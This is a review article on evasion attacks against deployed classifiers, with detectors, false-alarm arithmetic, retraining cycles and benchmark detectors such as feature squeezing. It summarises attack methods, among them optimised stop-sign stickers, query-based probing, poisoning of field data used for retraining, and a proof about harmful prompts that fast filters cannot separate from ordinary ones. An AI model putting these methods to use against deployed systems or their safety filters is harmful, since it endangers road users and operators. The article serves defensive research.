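# Detecting evasion attacks on deployed classifiers and updating the models afterwards

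## Evasion attacks, detectors and model updates

A classifier is a model trained to sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, but not the model, so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters, malware scanners, face-recognition systems and software that reads road signs. The operator of a deployed classifier can add a detector, which decides whether an input or series of inputs is part of an attack. The operator can also train a new version of the classifier on the flagged inputs. Both measures have drawbacks, largely because of false alarms, in which the detector flags an ordinary input.

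### The stop sign

The usual example of an evasion attack is an altered traffic sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that passes for graffiti, and a road-sign classifier labeled it a Speed Limit 45 sign. The attack worked in 100% of the lab test images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

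Eykholt and colleagues found the pattern by optimisation. In the simplest form of the problem, the attacker has an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a desired wrong class $y^*$, and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) = y^*$. To make the attack work on a street sign, Eykholt and colleagues also used a mask to keep the change on the sign's surface, searched for one pattern that would work across many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. An altered input like their sign is called an adversarial example.

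Cars on the market have proved harder to fool than the classifiers that researchers built and attacked themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial vehicle models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, surrogate model and vehicle, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment of the approach. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, since one success is enough. The hiding attacks did, however, work every time against some functions of some vehicles. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance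 Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a newer attack, DiffSign, which works pictures such as pandas into the altered sign so that it resembles street art. The paper shows the attack working on systems from leading production car brands.

### Evasion and poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard vocabulary for these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model at deployment time. A poisoning attack happens during training. An attacker could poison a model that reads road signs by adding wrongly labelled photographs of stop signs to its training data, or evade it by putting stickers on real signs once the model is in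 a car. Backdoor attacks need access at both stages, because the attacker first trains the model to respond to a trigger pattern and later includes that pattern in an input.

An operator who updates a classifier by retraining it on inputs from the field exposes it to poisoning as well as evasion, because whoever supplies those inputs can tamper with the training data.

Evasion attacks predate deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to 1988 and to work in 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that an attacker can use the gradient of a model's score to find an alteration that evades the model. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files with this method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

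### Why add a detector to a deployed classifier

The most direct remedy is a classifier that also gives the right answer on altered inputs, but the methods for building one have drawbacks. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input. Each prediction then needs hundreds to thousands of passes through the network, which is too many for real-time use, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead start from a classifier whose parameters are fixed at deployment, so the defender cannot retrain or modify it. Adding a detector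 beside this classifier does not change its answer on any ordinary input that the detector lets through.

In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) give a different kind of reason: the right answer is sometimes of no use to anyone. Suppose an attacker alters an image from a private collection, submits it and is the only person to receive the result. Classifying it correctly helps no honest user, but knowing that an attack is under way helps the operator a good deal. The argument is weaker for the stop sign, because the car needs the right answer, and knowing about the attack helps only if the car has something safe to do next.

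Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them.

### Where a detector can sit

A detector in front of the model examines only the input. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes one that computes similarity scores with CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, so the detector does not depend on which classifier it protects. According to the survey of earlier work in *FeatureLens* (2025), input-based detectors are general and efficient, while detectors that look inside the model are more accurate.

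A detector inside the model reads the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) attaches small auxiliary networks to selected intermediate layers and trains them without adversarial examples. This placement ties the detector to one classifier and requires access to that classifier's internals, which an operator who rents a model through an interface doesn't have.

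Detection scores based on the classifier's outputs take the least computation. The simplest is the probability the classifier gives its top class, on the theory that attacks often lower it. Another, the energy score, uses the raw scores of all classes. Neither needs an extra network to extract features. However, *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out that such scores may miss adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, and an attacker can try to produce such examples.

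The last place to look for an attack is the query log. An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still send it one variation after another and watch how the answers change. Vassilev and colleagues report that with recent methods, fewer than 1,000 queries are typically enough. A detector on the log looks for such a series. One existing method waits for queries on which the top two classes are nearly tied. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues that by then the attacker is close to success and could move to other accounts or to a surrogate model, so it looks for earlier signs in the sequence of probabilities that the classifier returns. A query log does not help with the stop sign, because the attacker works out the pattern elsewhere and the car's classifier receives only the finished version.

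### Rates, thresholds and adaptive attackers

Most detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a set value. Five terms describe how well this works.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The score above which the detector raises an alarm |
| Detection rate (true positive rate) | The share of attacked inputs that the detector flags |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | The share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags |
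| Base rate | The share of all inputs that are attacks |
| Alarm precision | The share of alarms that are real attacks |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary inputs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other over all thresholds, and the operator has to choose a point on it. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate. On one classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a detector by Zhang and colleagues caught at least 99% of the attacks at one attack strength but also refused 93.6% of the ordinary images. The definition of an attacked input also varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues count only alterations that change the classifier's answer and stay within a stated size.

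The first three terms describe the detector, while the base rate depends on where it is deployed. Alarm precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, so when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low.

An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for an alteration that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. Older papers often tested against attackers who knew everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector, a case that Miller and colleagues report under the confusing name "zero knowledge". Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and more recent papers such as *GraphRectify* (2026) acknowledge that a detector has to face attacks designed to evade it. A detection rate measured only on attackers unaware of the detector is best read as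 an upper limit.

### What follows an alarm

The simplest response is to refuse the input and return no class. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a refused input goes to a fallback that depends on the setting, such as a second identity check at a face-recognition gate. If the alarm is false, a legitimate user has to prove their identity again or stay outside. Miller and colleagues add that someone probing the model learns less from a refusal than from an answer.

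Having a person review alarms suits work that can wait, such as content moderation, but it takes staff time for every alarm, true or false. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that passes low-confidence inputs to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, most of them made by attackers who had cropped, masked or blurred an image. The other 4,500 also went to the analysts, though they were not all false alarms in the strict sense, because the system was flagging uncertainty rather than evasion. Human review is too slow for a car, whose vision system has only tens of milliseconds available, according to Zhang and colleagues.

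A machine that acts on a classifier's output can take a safe action when it detects an attack. Miller and colleagues propose that a vehicle which detects an attack on its image recognition should slow down, pull over, stop and await instructions. A voice-controlled machine might go into sleep mode, and a clinic would take a new scan before anyone makes a diagnosis. They offer these as examples, and their own experiments used small images of digits and everyday objects. Zhang and colleagues write that a driving system can tolerate cautious refusals in this way, which seems optimistic. A car encounters a great many signs, and each false alarm would make it pull over for an ordinary one, delaying the passengers and creating some danger for the traffic behind.

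Services that can identify their users can block a suspected attacker's account. However, a false alarm then cuts off a paying customer for longer than a single query, and a real attacker may just open another account. Miller and colleagues recognise that it is difficult to serve honest users and attackers with one classifier, and they consider detection practical in that setting only if the operator sets the false alarm rate low enough.

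Finally, the operator can store the flagged input for retraining, alone or along with any of the other responses. If the alarm is false, storing the input does the user no immediate harm, but labeling it takes someone's time. If nobody labels the stored inputs and the operator treats them all as attacks, false alarms can do damage later.

### Two senses of "boosted"

"Boosting" a detector has two meanings in the literature. One is making it run faster or with fewer resources. Chen and Ray (2024), in *GERALT*, estimate that naively adding a detection network to a classifier needs about twice the computation of running the classifier alone. That is a serious obstacle on an edge device, such as a camera or vehicle computer that runs the model itself with little power and memory. They combine a smaller detection network with an accelerator, a chip design for running neural networks quickly.

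In the other sense, boosting a detector means making it stronger, so that it catches more attacks at the same false alarm rate. Engineers do this by combining several detectors or by training one further. In machine learning, "boosting" also refers more narrowly to a family of methods that train many simple models in sequence, each on the errors of those before it. *FeatureLens* uses one of these methods, XGBoost, among its classifiers. Making a detector stronger can also make it slower, since a combination of detectors generally takes more computation than any one of them.

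### The update cycle

An update begins when the detector flags suspicious inputs. Staff collect them, discard the false alarms and give each adversarial example its correct label, such as "stop sign" for a stop sign with stickers on it. In adversarial retraining, engineers then train the classifier further on these examples, usually mixed with ordinary data. They test the new version on ordinary and attacked inputs and release it. Attackers can study the new version too, so the cycle repeats.

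Attackers can poison the training data at the collecting step. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual drift in the signals. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the operators collect this data, and the retrained detector will then miss the real attack.

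Retraining also changes the model that the detector monitors. A detector that reads internal layers or output scores was fitted to the old version's behavior on normal inputs, so the operator has to check the threshold again at each release and may have to refit the detector. Retraining can also reduce false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples, the detector's false alarm rate fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and it still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

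## What probability and proof say about false alarms

Whether a false alarm rate of 1% is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are and what the operator does after an alarm. Bayes' rule accounts for the rarity, and a short calculation of expected losses accounts for the response. The main theoretical result on how good a detector can get is a proof that a detector able to handle every small alteration could be turned into a classifier that somewhat smaller alterations cannot fool.

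### How many alarms are real

Let $b$ be the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. Out of $N$ inputs, $bN$ are attacks, and the detector flags $bDN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ inputs are ordinary, and the detector flags $(1-b)FN$ of those. Alarm precision is therefore

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}$$

Suppose a service receives one million inputs a day and 100 of them are attacks. The table compares three detectors that each catch 95 of the 100.

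| False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

With the first detector, staff would review more than 500 alarms for each real one. Catching more attacks would barely improve the second detector's precision, which would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1% if it caught all 100. Halving its false alarm rate would raise precision to 16%. As a rule of thumb, when attacks are rare and the detector catches most of them, the false alarm rate must be about as low as the base rate, here one in 10,000, for half of the alarms to be real.

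Precision measured on a test set can therefore be very misleading. If half the test inputs are attacks, the first detector has a precision of 95%.

An operator can raise the base rate by running the detector only on inputs that look suspicious. In the phishing-page system described earlier, 100 of the 4,600 low-confidence inputs were adversarial examples, a base rate of about 2.2%. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate on those inputs would raise 95 real alarms and 225 false ones, for a precision of 30%. However, the detector would never run on attacks that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

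### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

Computer security had this problem before anyone built detectors for neural networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small office network that logs one million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore two intrusion records in every 100,000. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and its false alarm rate is only one in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% are real.

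Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so this network has 100,000 events a day. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expects the officer to stop looking soon if 98% of the alarms are false. He had no experiments on security staff to support this and relied instead on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies seemed to indicate that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

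Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while a few of the best came close to meeting it. The base rate is the weak point in the argument, since he assumed it and says that others should measure it. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate, because intrusions would have to be far more common before precision stopped being a problem.

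Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) repeated the exercise for a large network carrying 2.5 terabytes a day, or roughly 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of packets cause a false alarm, which Erbacher considers typical or even optimistic, analysts face about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need some 37,000 analysts. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that a person examines every flagged packet separately. Erbacher accepts that judging whole sessions would reduce the problem, but objects that nobody has validated the view that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance.

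Erbacher also found that papers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. In some papers it is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags, in others the share of alarms that are false, and in others the share of attacks that the detector misses. The second detector in the table above has a false alarm rate of 0.1% by the first definition and 91.3% by the second. He also does not accept accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, as a substitute. In the example, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

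### Alarms per hour

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a detector checks each frame separately and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises 108 false alarms an hour on average. At 0.001% it still raises about one an hour, which is too many for a car that pulls over at every alarm.

The 108 alarms will tend to come in runs. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene in the same light, so whatever made the detector flag the first, such as glare on a wet sign, is usually still there in the second. The runs don't change the average of 108 alarms an hour, but if a run lasts ten frames on average, the passengers experience about 11 incidents an hour.

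This matters most when an engineer tries to suppress false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row. If errors on neighbouring frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, and the camera would raise a false alarm about once in 9,000 hours. If instead a false flag on one frame carries over to the next 90% of the time, runs of false flags last ten frames on average, 81% of them reach three frames, and the camera still raises about nine false alarms an hour. The 90% is only an illustration, and a real value has to be measured on continuous video rather than on unrelated photographs.

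The false alarm rate also depends on what is counted. Axelsson raised this as the "unit of analysis" problem, the problem of deciding how much data a detector should examine before one can say it has missed an attack. For a car reading road signs, the approach to one sign is a more natural unit than a video frame. Suppose an approach lasts three seconds, or 90 frames, and the detector flags 0.1% of ordinary frames. If the errors are independent, the car gets at least one false alarm on 8.6% of ordinary signs. If the detector always flags either all 90 frames or none, it gets one on only 0.1% of them. The same false alarm rate per frame can therefore give rates per sign that differ by a factor of more than 80.

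### When an alarm is worth raising

A low alarm precision is not always a reason to keep quiet. Let $p$ be the probability that a given input is an attack, after taking into account what the detector has seen, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm costs $c_F$ if it is false, so its expected cost is $(1-p)c_F$. Staying silent costs $c_M$ if the input is an attack, so its expected cost is $p\,c_M$. The operator should raise the alarm when $(1-p)c_F < p\,c_M$, which rearranges to

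$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general version of this rule. When a false alarm and a missed attack are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, and it falls as missed attacks become more harmful.

Suppose a face-recognition gate asks flagged visitors for a second identity check. If the check does 1 unit of harm in time and annoyance, and letting in an impostor does 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The gate should therefore ask for the check even if the visitor is almost certainly honest. The threshold is higher for a more disruptive response, such as an online service blocking the account behind a flagged input. If losing an honest customer does 250 units of harm and missing an attack does 1,000, the threshold is 20%.

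The next table applies these costs to the three detectors from before, with one million inputs and 100 attacks a day.

| False alarm rate | Daily cost, identity check | Daily cost, blocked account |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | about 55,000 | about 12.5 million |
| 0.1% | about 6,000 | about 255,000 |
| 0.001% | about 5,000 | about 7,500 |

At the gate, using even the detector whose alarms are more than 99% false is better than using none. But for the service that blocks accounts, the detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate does more harm than the attacks would.

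Correct decisions sometimes cause losses too. A car that pulls over loses the same time whether the alarm is real or false. Elkan similarly notes that a bank that rejects a loan applicant has the same cash position whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If a real alarm also causes a loss of $c_F$, the condition for raising it becomes $c_F < p\,c_M$, or $p > c_F/c_M$. In the account example, this raises the threshold from 20% to 25%. If stopping is as dangerous as misreading the sign, the car should never stop. When losses vary between inputs, as when misreading a stop sign is worse than misreading a parking sign, each input has its own threshold.

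The rule takes a probability as input, but most detectors produce a score that isn't one. Even a detector trained to output probabilities usually has the wrong base rate built in. Suppose half of its training inputs were attacks and it outputs a 99% probability of attack, or odds of 99 to 1. In a deployment with one attack in 10,000 inputs, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, and the corrected probability is about 1%. That is high enough to justify the identity check but far too low to justify blocking the account. Elkan proves the correction under the assumption that attacks and ordinary inputs each look the same as they did in training. Adaptive attackers violate this assumption by changing what attacks look like.

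*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes another approach, thresholding, which skips the probabilities and picks the candidate threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out data. The held-out data then need a realistic base rate, or weights that imitate one. For intrusion detectors, Ulvila and Gaffney's *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003) similarly combines the ROC curve with the costs of mistakes and the prior probability of an intrusion to find the point on the curve with the lowest expected cost. Two operators with the same detector may therefore be right to choose different thresholds if their costs or base rates differ.

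*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, and that ignoring all alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms as a middle course.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

All of this takes the detection rate and false alarm rate as given. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for small alterations, noticing that an image has been tampered with is closer in difficulty to working out what it originally showed than many researchers thought. Those researchers had hoped that good values of both rates would be easy to reach, because detection seemed the easier task.

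In his definition, a detector is a function that takes one input and either returns a class or refuses, so the term covers both the protected classifier and the detector added to it. Let $x$ be an ordinary input with correct class $y$. The detector is robust on $x$ at distance $e$ if it classifies $x$ as $y$ and, for every altered input within distance $e$ of $x$, either returns $y$ or refuses. Refusing $x$ itself counts as a failure, so a detector cannot do well by refusing everything. The distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which means a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

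From such a detector Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector returns a class, output that class.
2. If the detector refuses, search the inputs within distance $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. Call it $x'$ and output the detector's class for $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, output a random class.

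Suppose that the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $e$ and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $e/2$, to $\hat{x}$. The claim is that this classifier gives the right answer for any such $\hat{x}$.

- If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its answer is $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is well within distance $e$ of $x$.
- If the detector refuses $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because the original $x$ lies within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it.
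- The search may find some other input $x'$ instead. But $x'$ is at most $e/2$ from $\hat{x}$, which is at most $e/2$ from $x$, so $x'$ is at most $e$ from $x$. Since the detector accepts $x'$, its answer there must also be $y$.

If the detector fails on 10% of ordinary inputs in this sense, the classifier fails on at most 10%. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, where a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

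The search in step 2 makes this classifier unusable in practice. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If each number can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are $9^{3072}$ candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Engineers usually search such spaces by following gradients, but a neural network detector has a very irregular surface, so a gradient search can miss the accepted inputs that the proof guarantees exist.

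The reverse construction also works, but it causes false alarms. The detector uses a classifier that is robust at distance $e/2$, and refuses any input that has a differently classified input within $e/2$. If it accepts an altered input $\hat{x}$ at distance $e$ from $x$, then every input within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ gets the same class as $\hat{x}$. This includes the point halfway between $\hat{x}$ and $x$, which the classifier gets right because it is only $e/2$ from $x$, so the class of $\hat{x}$ is correct too. However, the detector also refuses every ordinary input that lies too close to a boundary between classes, and its accuracy on unaltered inputs drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose detector refused far fewer ordinary images after adversarial training made the classifier more robust.

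### What strong detection claims imply

Tramèr argues that his proof bears on published detectors even though the classifier it constructs is unusable. The construction needs no extra training data, only extra computation when the classifier answers. As far as anyone knew when he wrote, robust classifiers were held back by a shortage of data, and no one had found a way to make them more robust by spending a lot of computation on each answer. A very strong detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in classification too. He admits that he cannot rule out such a breakthrough, so the proof is a reason to be suspicious of very strong detectors but does not refute any particular one.

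Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. For those that reported only error rates, he estimated the share of inputs on which the detector fails by adding the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The sum may count some failures twice, which would overstate the failure rate and make the detector's claim look more plausible. In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim still implied a classifier much better than the best one known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their detector had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. Tramèr says the main reason for such claims is that most of the papers did not test against adaptive attackers.

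Testing against adaptive attackers did not always prevent the problem. One detector for images of handwritten digits caught at least 95% of adaptive attacks, with a false alarm rate of up to 20%, even when the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn one digit into another, so a stronger attack would almost certainly have evaded the detector.

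The factor of two also appears in certified defences, whose guarantees are mathematical and don't depend on which attacks were tried. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Tramèr warns that the argument is weaker for certified defences, since extra computation can plausibly improve certificates.

### Attacks and detectors outside the proof

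Tramèr's theorem covers detectors that judge each input separately. A detector that uses the query log may accept an image on the first query and refuse the same image after 500 near-copies. Step 2 of the construction then fails, because whether the detector accepts an input also depends on earlier queries. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that such detectors do better, but this is not evidence that they do.

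The theorem also fits adversarial patches badly, such as stickers on a stop sign. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and Tramèr points out that this measure does not obey the triangle inequality. The theorem does not rule out a fast detector for a task that has no fast robust classifier, because the classifier it produces is slow. A detector that catches only attacks made with common tools can still be useful, as long as nobody presents its detection rate as robustness to every alteration.

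The definition also assigns no penalty for refusing an altered input, however small the alteration. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a loss for these refusals that depends on the size of the alteration. A designer can use this loss to penalise a detector for refusing an image that has barely changed, which is closer to how an operator would count false alarms.

The factor of two can fail when the defender trains after seeing the inputs. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) studies classifiers that train on the unlabelled test inputs, which may have been altered, before classifying them. This training guarantees robustness only around particular inputs, but the reverse construction needs it across a whole neighbourhood. The paper's proof therefore uses a third of the distance instead of half.

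More recent theory limits the computing power of both attacker and defender. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for specially constructed language models, there are harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from ordinary ones. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) lets the attacker submit any inputs, not only slightly altered ones, and judges the defender on a whole batch. It proves that every classification task learnable with a modest amount of computation has either an attack that beats all much weaker defenders or a defence that holds against all much weaker attackers. Here "much weaker" means having less than about the square root of the other side's computing resources.

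To hold in this sense, a defence need only answer the attacker's batch mostly correctly or flag it at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. Gluch and colleagues do not require the rate on ordinary inputs to be low. For one choice of parameters, they guarantee a difference of only 0.001 between the two rates. If the defence flagged about half of all ordinary inputs, an operator would need around a million inputs to tell a difference that small from chance, and a single alarm would be almost no evidence of an attack.

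## Benchmark experiments on detectors added to a classifier

Researchers usually test a detector on a public collection of images. They take a trained classifier, run standard attacks on images it was not trained on, and count how many altered and how many ordinary images the detector flags. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a much larger and more varied set of photographs.

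The attacks are also standard. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount in a single step. The basic iterative method repeats this in several smaller steps. Carlini-Wagner attacks search for longer and usually find a smaller change.

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker did not know about the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) later showed that adaptive attackers could defeat many of the early designs. Adaptive attacks do not affect the false alarm rates, which depend only on ordinary inputs.

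### Feature squeezing

An image usually contains more detail than a classifier needs, and an attacker can hide an alteration in the surplus. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector that removes some of the detail and checks whether the classifier changes its mind. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image as received and keep the probabilities of all classes.
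2. Make one or more simplified ("squeezed") copies of the image.
3. Run the same classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original ones.
5. Take the largest of these sums as the score, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

If $p_i(x)$ is the probability of class $i$ for image $x$, and $s_j(x)$ is the copy made by squeezer $j$, the score is

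$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j \sum_i \left| p_i(x) - p_i(s_j(x)) \right|$$

The score is 0 if the probabilities don't change, and reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and certain of another afterwards.

Xu and colleagues used three kinds of squeezer. The first reduces the number of brightness levels, in the extreme case to black and white. A dark pixel with brightness 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 then becomes black, even if an attacker has raised it to 0.4. The second replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated altered pixels. The third smooths each patch of the image by averaging it with similar patches elsewhere.

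Suppose a classifier distinguishes stop signs, yield signs and speed limit signs, and the threshold is 1.14, about the value Xu and colleagues arrived at for CIFAR-10. The table gives invented probabilities for four images, in the order stop, yield, speed limit.

| Image | Before squeezing | After squeezing | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.86, 0.09, 0.05 | 0.08 | No alarm |
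| Altered stop sign | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.40 | Alarm |
| Altered stop sign, stronger alteration | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.20 | Missed attack |
| Ordinary stop sign, small and far away | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.20 | False alarm |

For the second image, the score is 0.65 + 0.05 + 0.70 = 1.40. In the third image, the alteration is large enough to survive squeezing, so the classifier gives nearly the same wrong answer with and without squeezing. The last image is unaltered, but smoothing blurs the lettering that the classifier relied on.

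Choosing the threshold takes only ordinary images. Xu and colleagues set it so that no more than 5% of them scored above it. Their data contained 100 adversarial examples from each of nine to eleven attack settings, and as many ordinary images as adversarial examples overall. They used half of the ordinary images to set the threshold, then measured the detection and false positive rates on other images.

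| Images | Detection rate | Intended false alarm rate | Measured false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | at most 5% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | at most 5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | at most 5% | 8.3% |

On ImageNet the detector raised about two thirds more false alarms than intended. Some of this may be chance, because the test included only about 450 ordinary ImageNet images and the excess was only about 15 of them. The threshold was also set using a similarly small number of images. An operator who set a threshold this way would still have to expect errors of this size.

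Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 98% to 100% of Carlini-Wagner examples but only 21% of those made with the fast gradient sign method and 55% of those made with the basic iterative method. On ImageNet the rates for these two older attacks were 43% and 64%. Xu and colleagues were surprised by the low rates and suspect that the older attacks make larger changes than their squeezers can remove. An operator who tested only against Carlini-Wagner attacks would have greatly overestimated how many adversarial examples the detector catches.

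A squeezer that works well on one kind of image can fail on another. Reducing MNIST digits to black and white lowers the classifier's accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%, and 95% of ordinary digits get a score below 0.0005. The threshold can therefore be very low, and this squeezer alone detects 90% of attacks. Reducing CIFAR-10 photographs to one bit per colour removes most of the information the classifier uses. Xu and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 1.9997, almost the maximum score, to keep false alarms below 5%, and the detector then found only 1.3% of attacks. Different squeezers also detect different attacks, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives as a reason to use several together.

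Feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues' detector, also caught fewer attacks when they lowered its false alarm rate to compare it with MagNet. MagNet uses networks trained to reproduce ordinary images and treats a poor reproduction as a sign of attack. At a false alarm rate of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 78.8% of successful attacks, down from 98.2%, while MagNet did better at 95.6%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing did better, catching 61.9% to MagNet's 50.5%.

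Feature squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged and takes almost no training, but the classifier has to run once more on every input for each squeezer.

### A detector network on an internal layer

Instead of comparing two answers, a detector can learn directly what attacks look like inside the classifier. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small neural network to one of the classifier's internal layers. It receives that layer's activations and outputs a probability that the input is adversarial. They trained it in four steps:

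1. Train the classifier on ordinary images as usual.
2. Use one attack to make an altered version of every training image.
3. Freeze the classifier, so that its parameters no longer change.
4. Train the attached network to tell the ordinary images from the altered ones.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 32 layers and classified 91.3% of ordinary test images correctly. For most attacks, the detector worked best on a middle layer. Metzen and colleagues point out that such a layer represents fairly abstract features but keeps the full spatial detail. The detector was correct on more than 80% of images for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and on more than 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. People could not see the alterations at any of these settings.

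These percentages are accuracies on a test set in which half the images were altered, and they don't determine the false alarm rate. On such a set, accuracy is the average of the detection rate $D$ and the share of ordinary images that pass, $1-F$:

$$A = \frac{D + (1-F)}{2}$$

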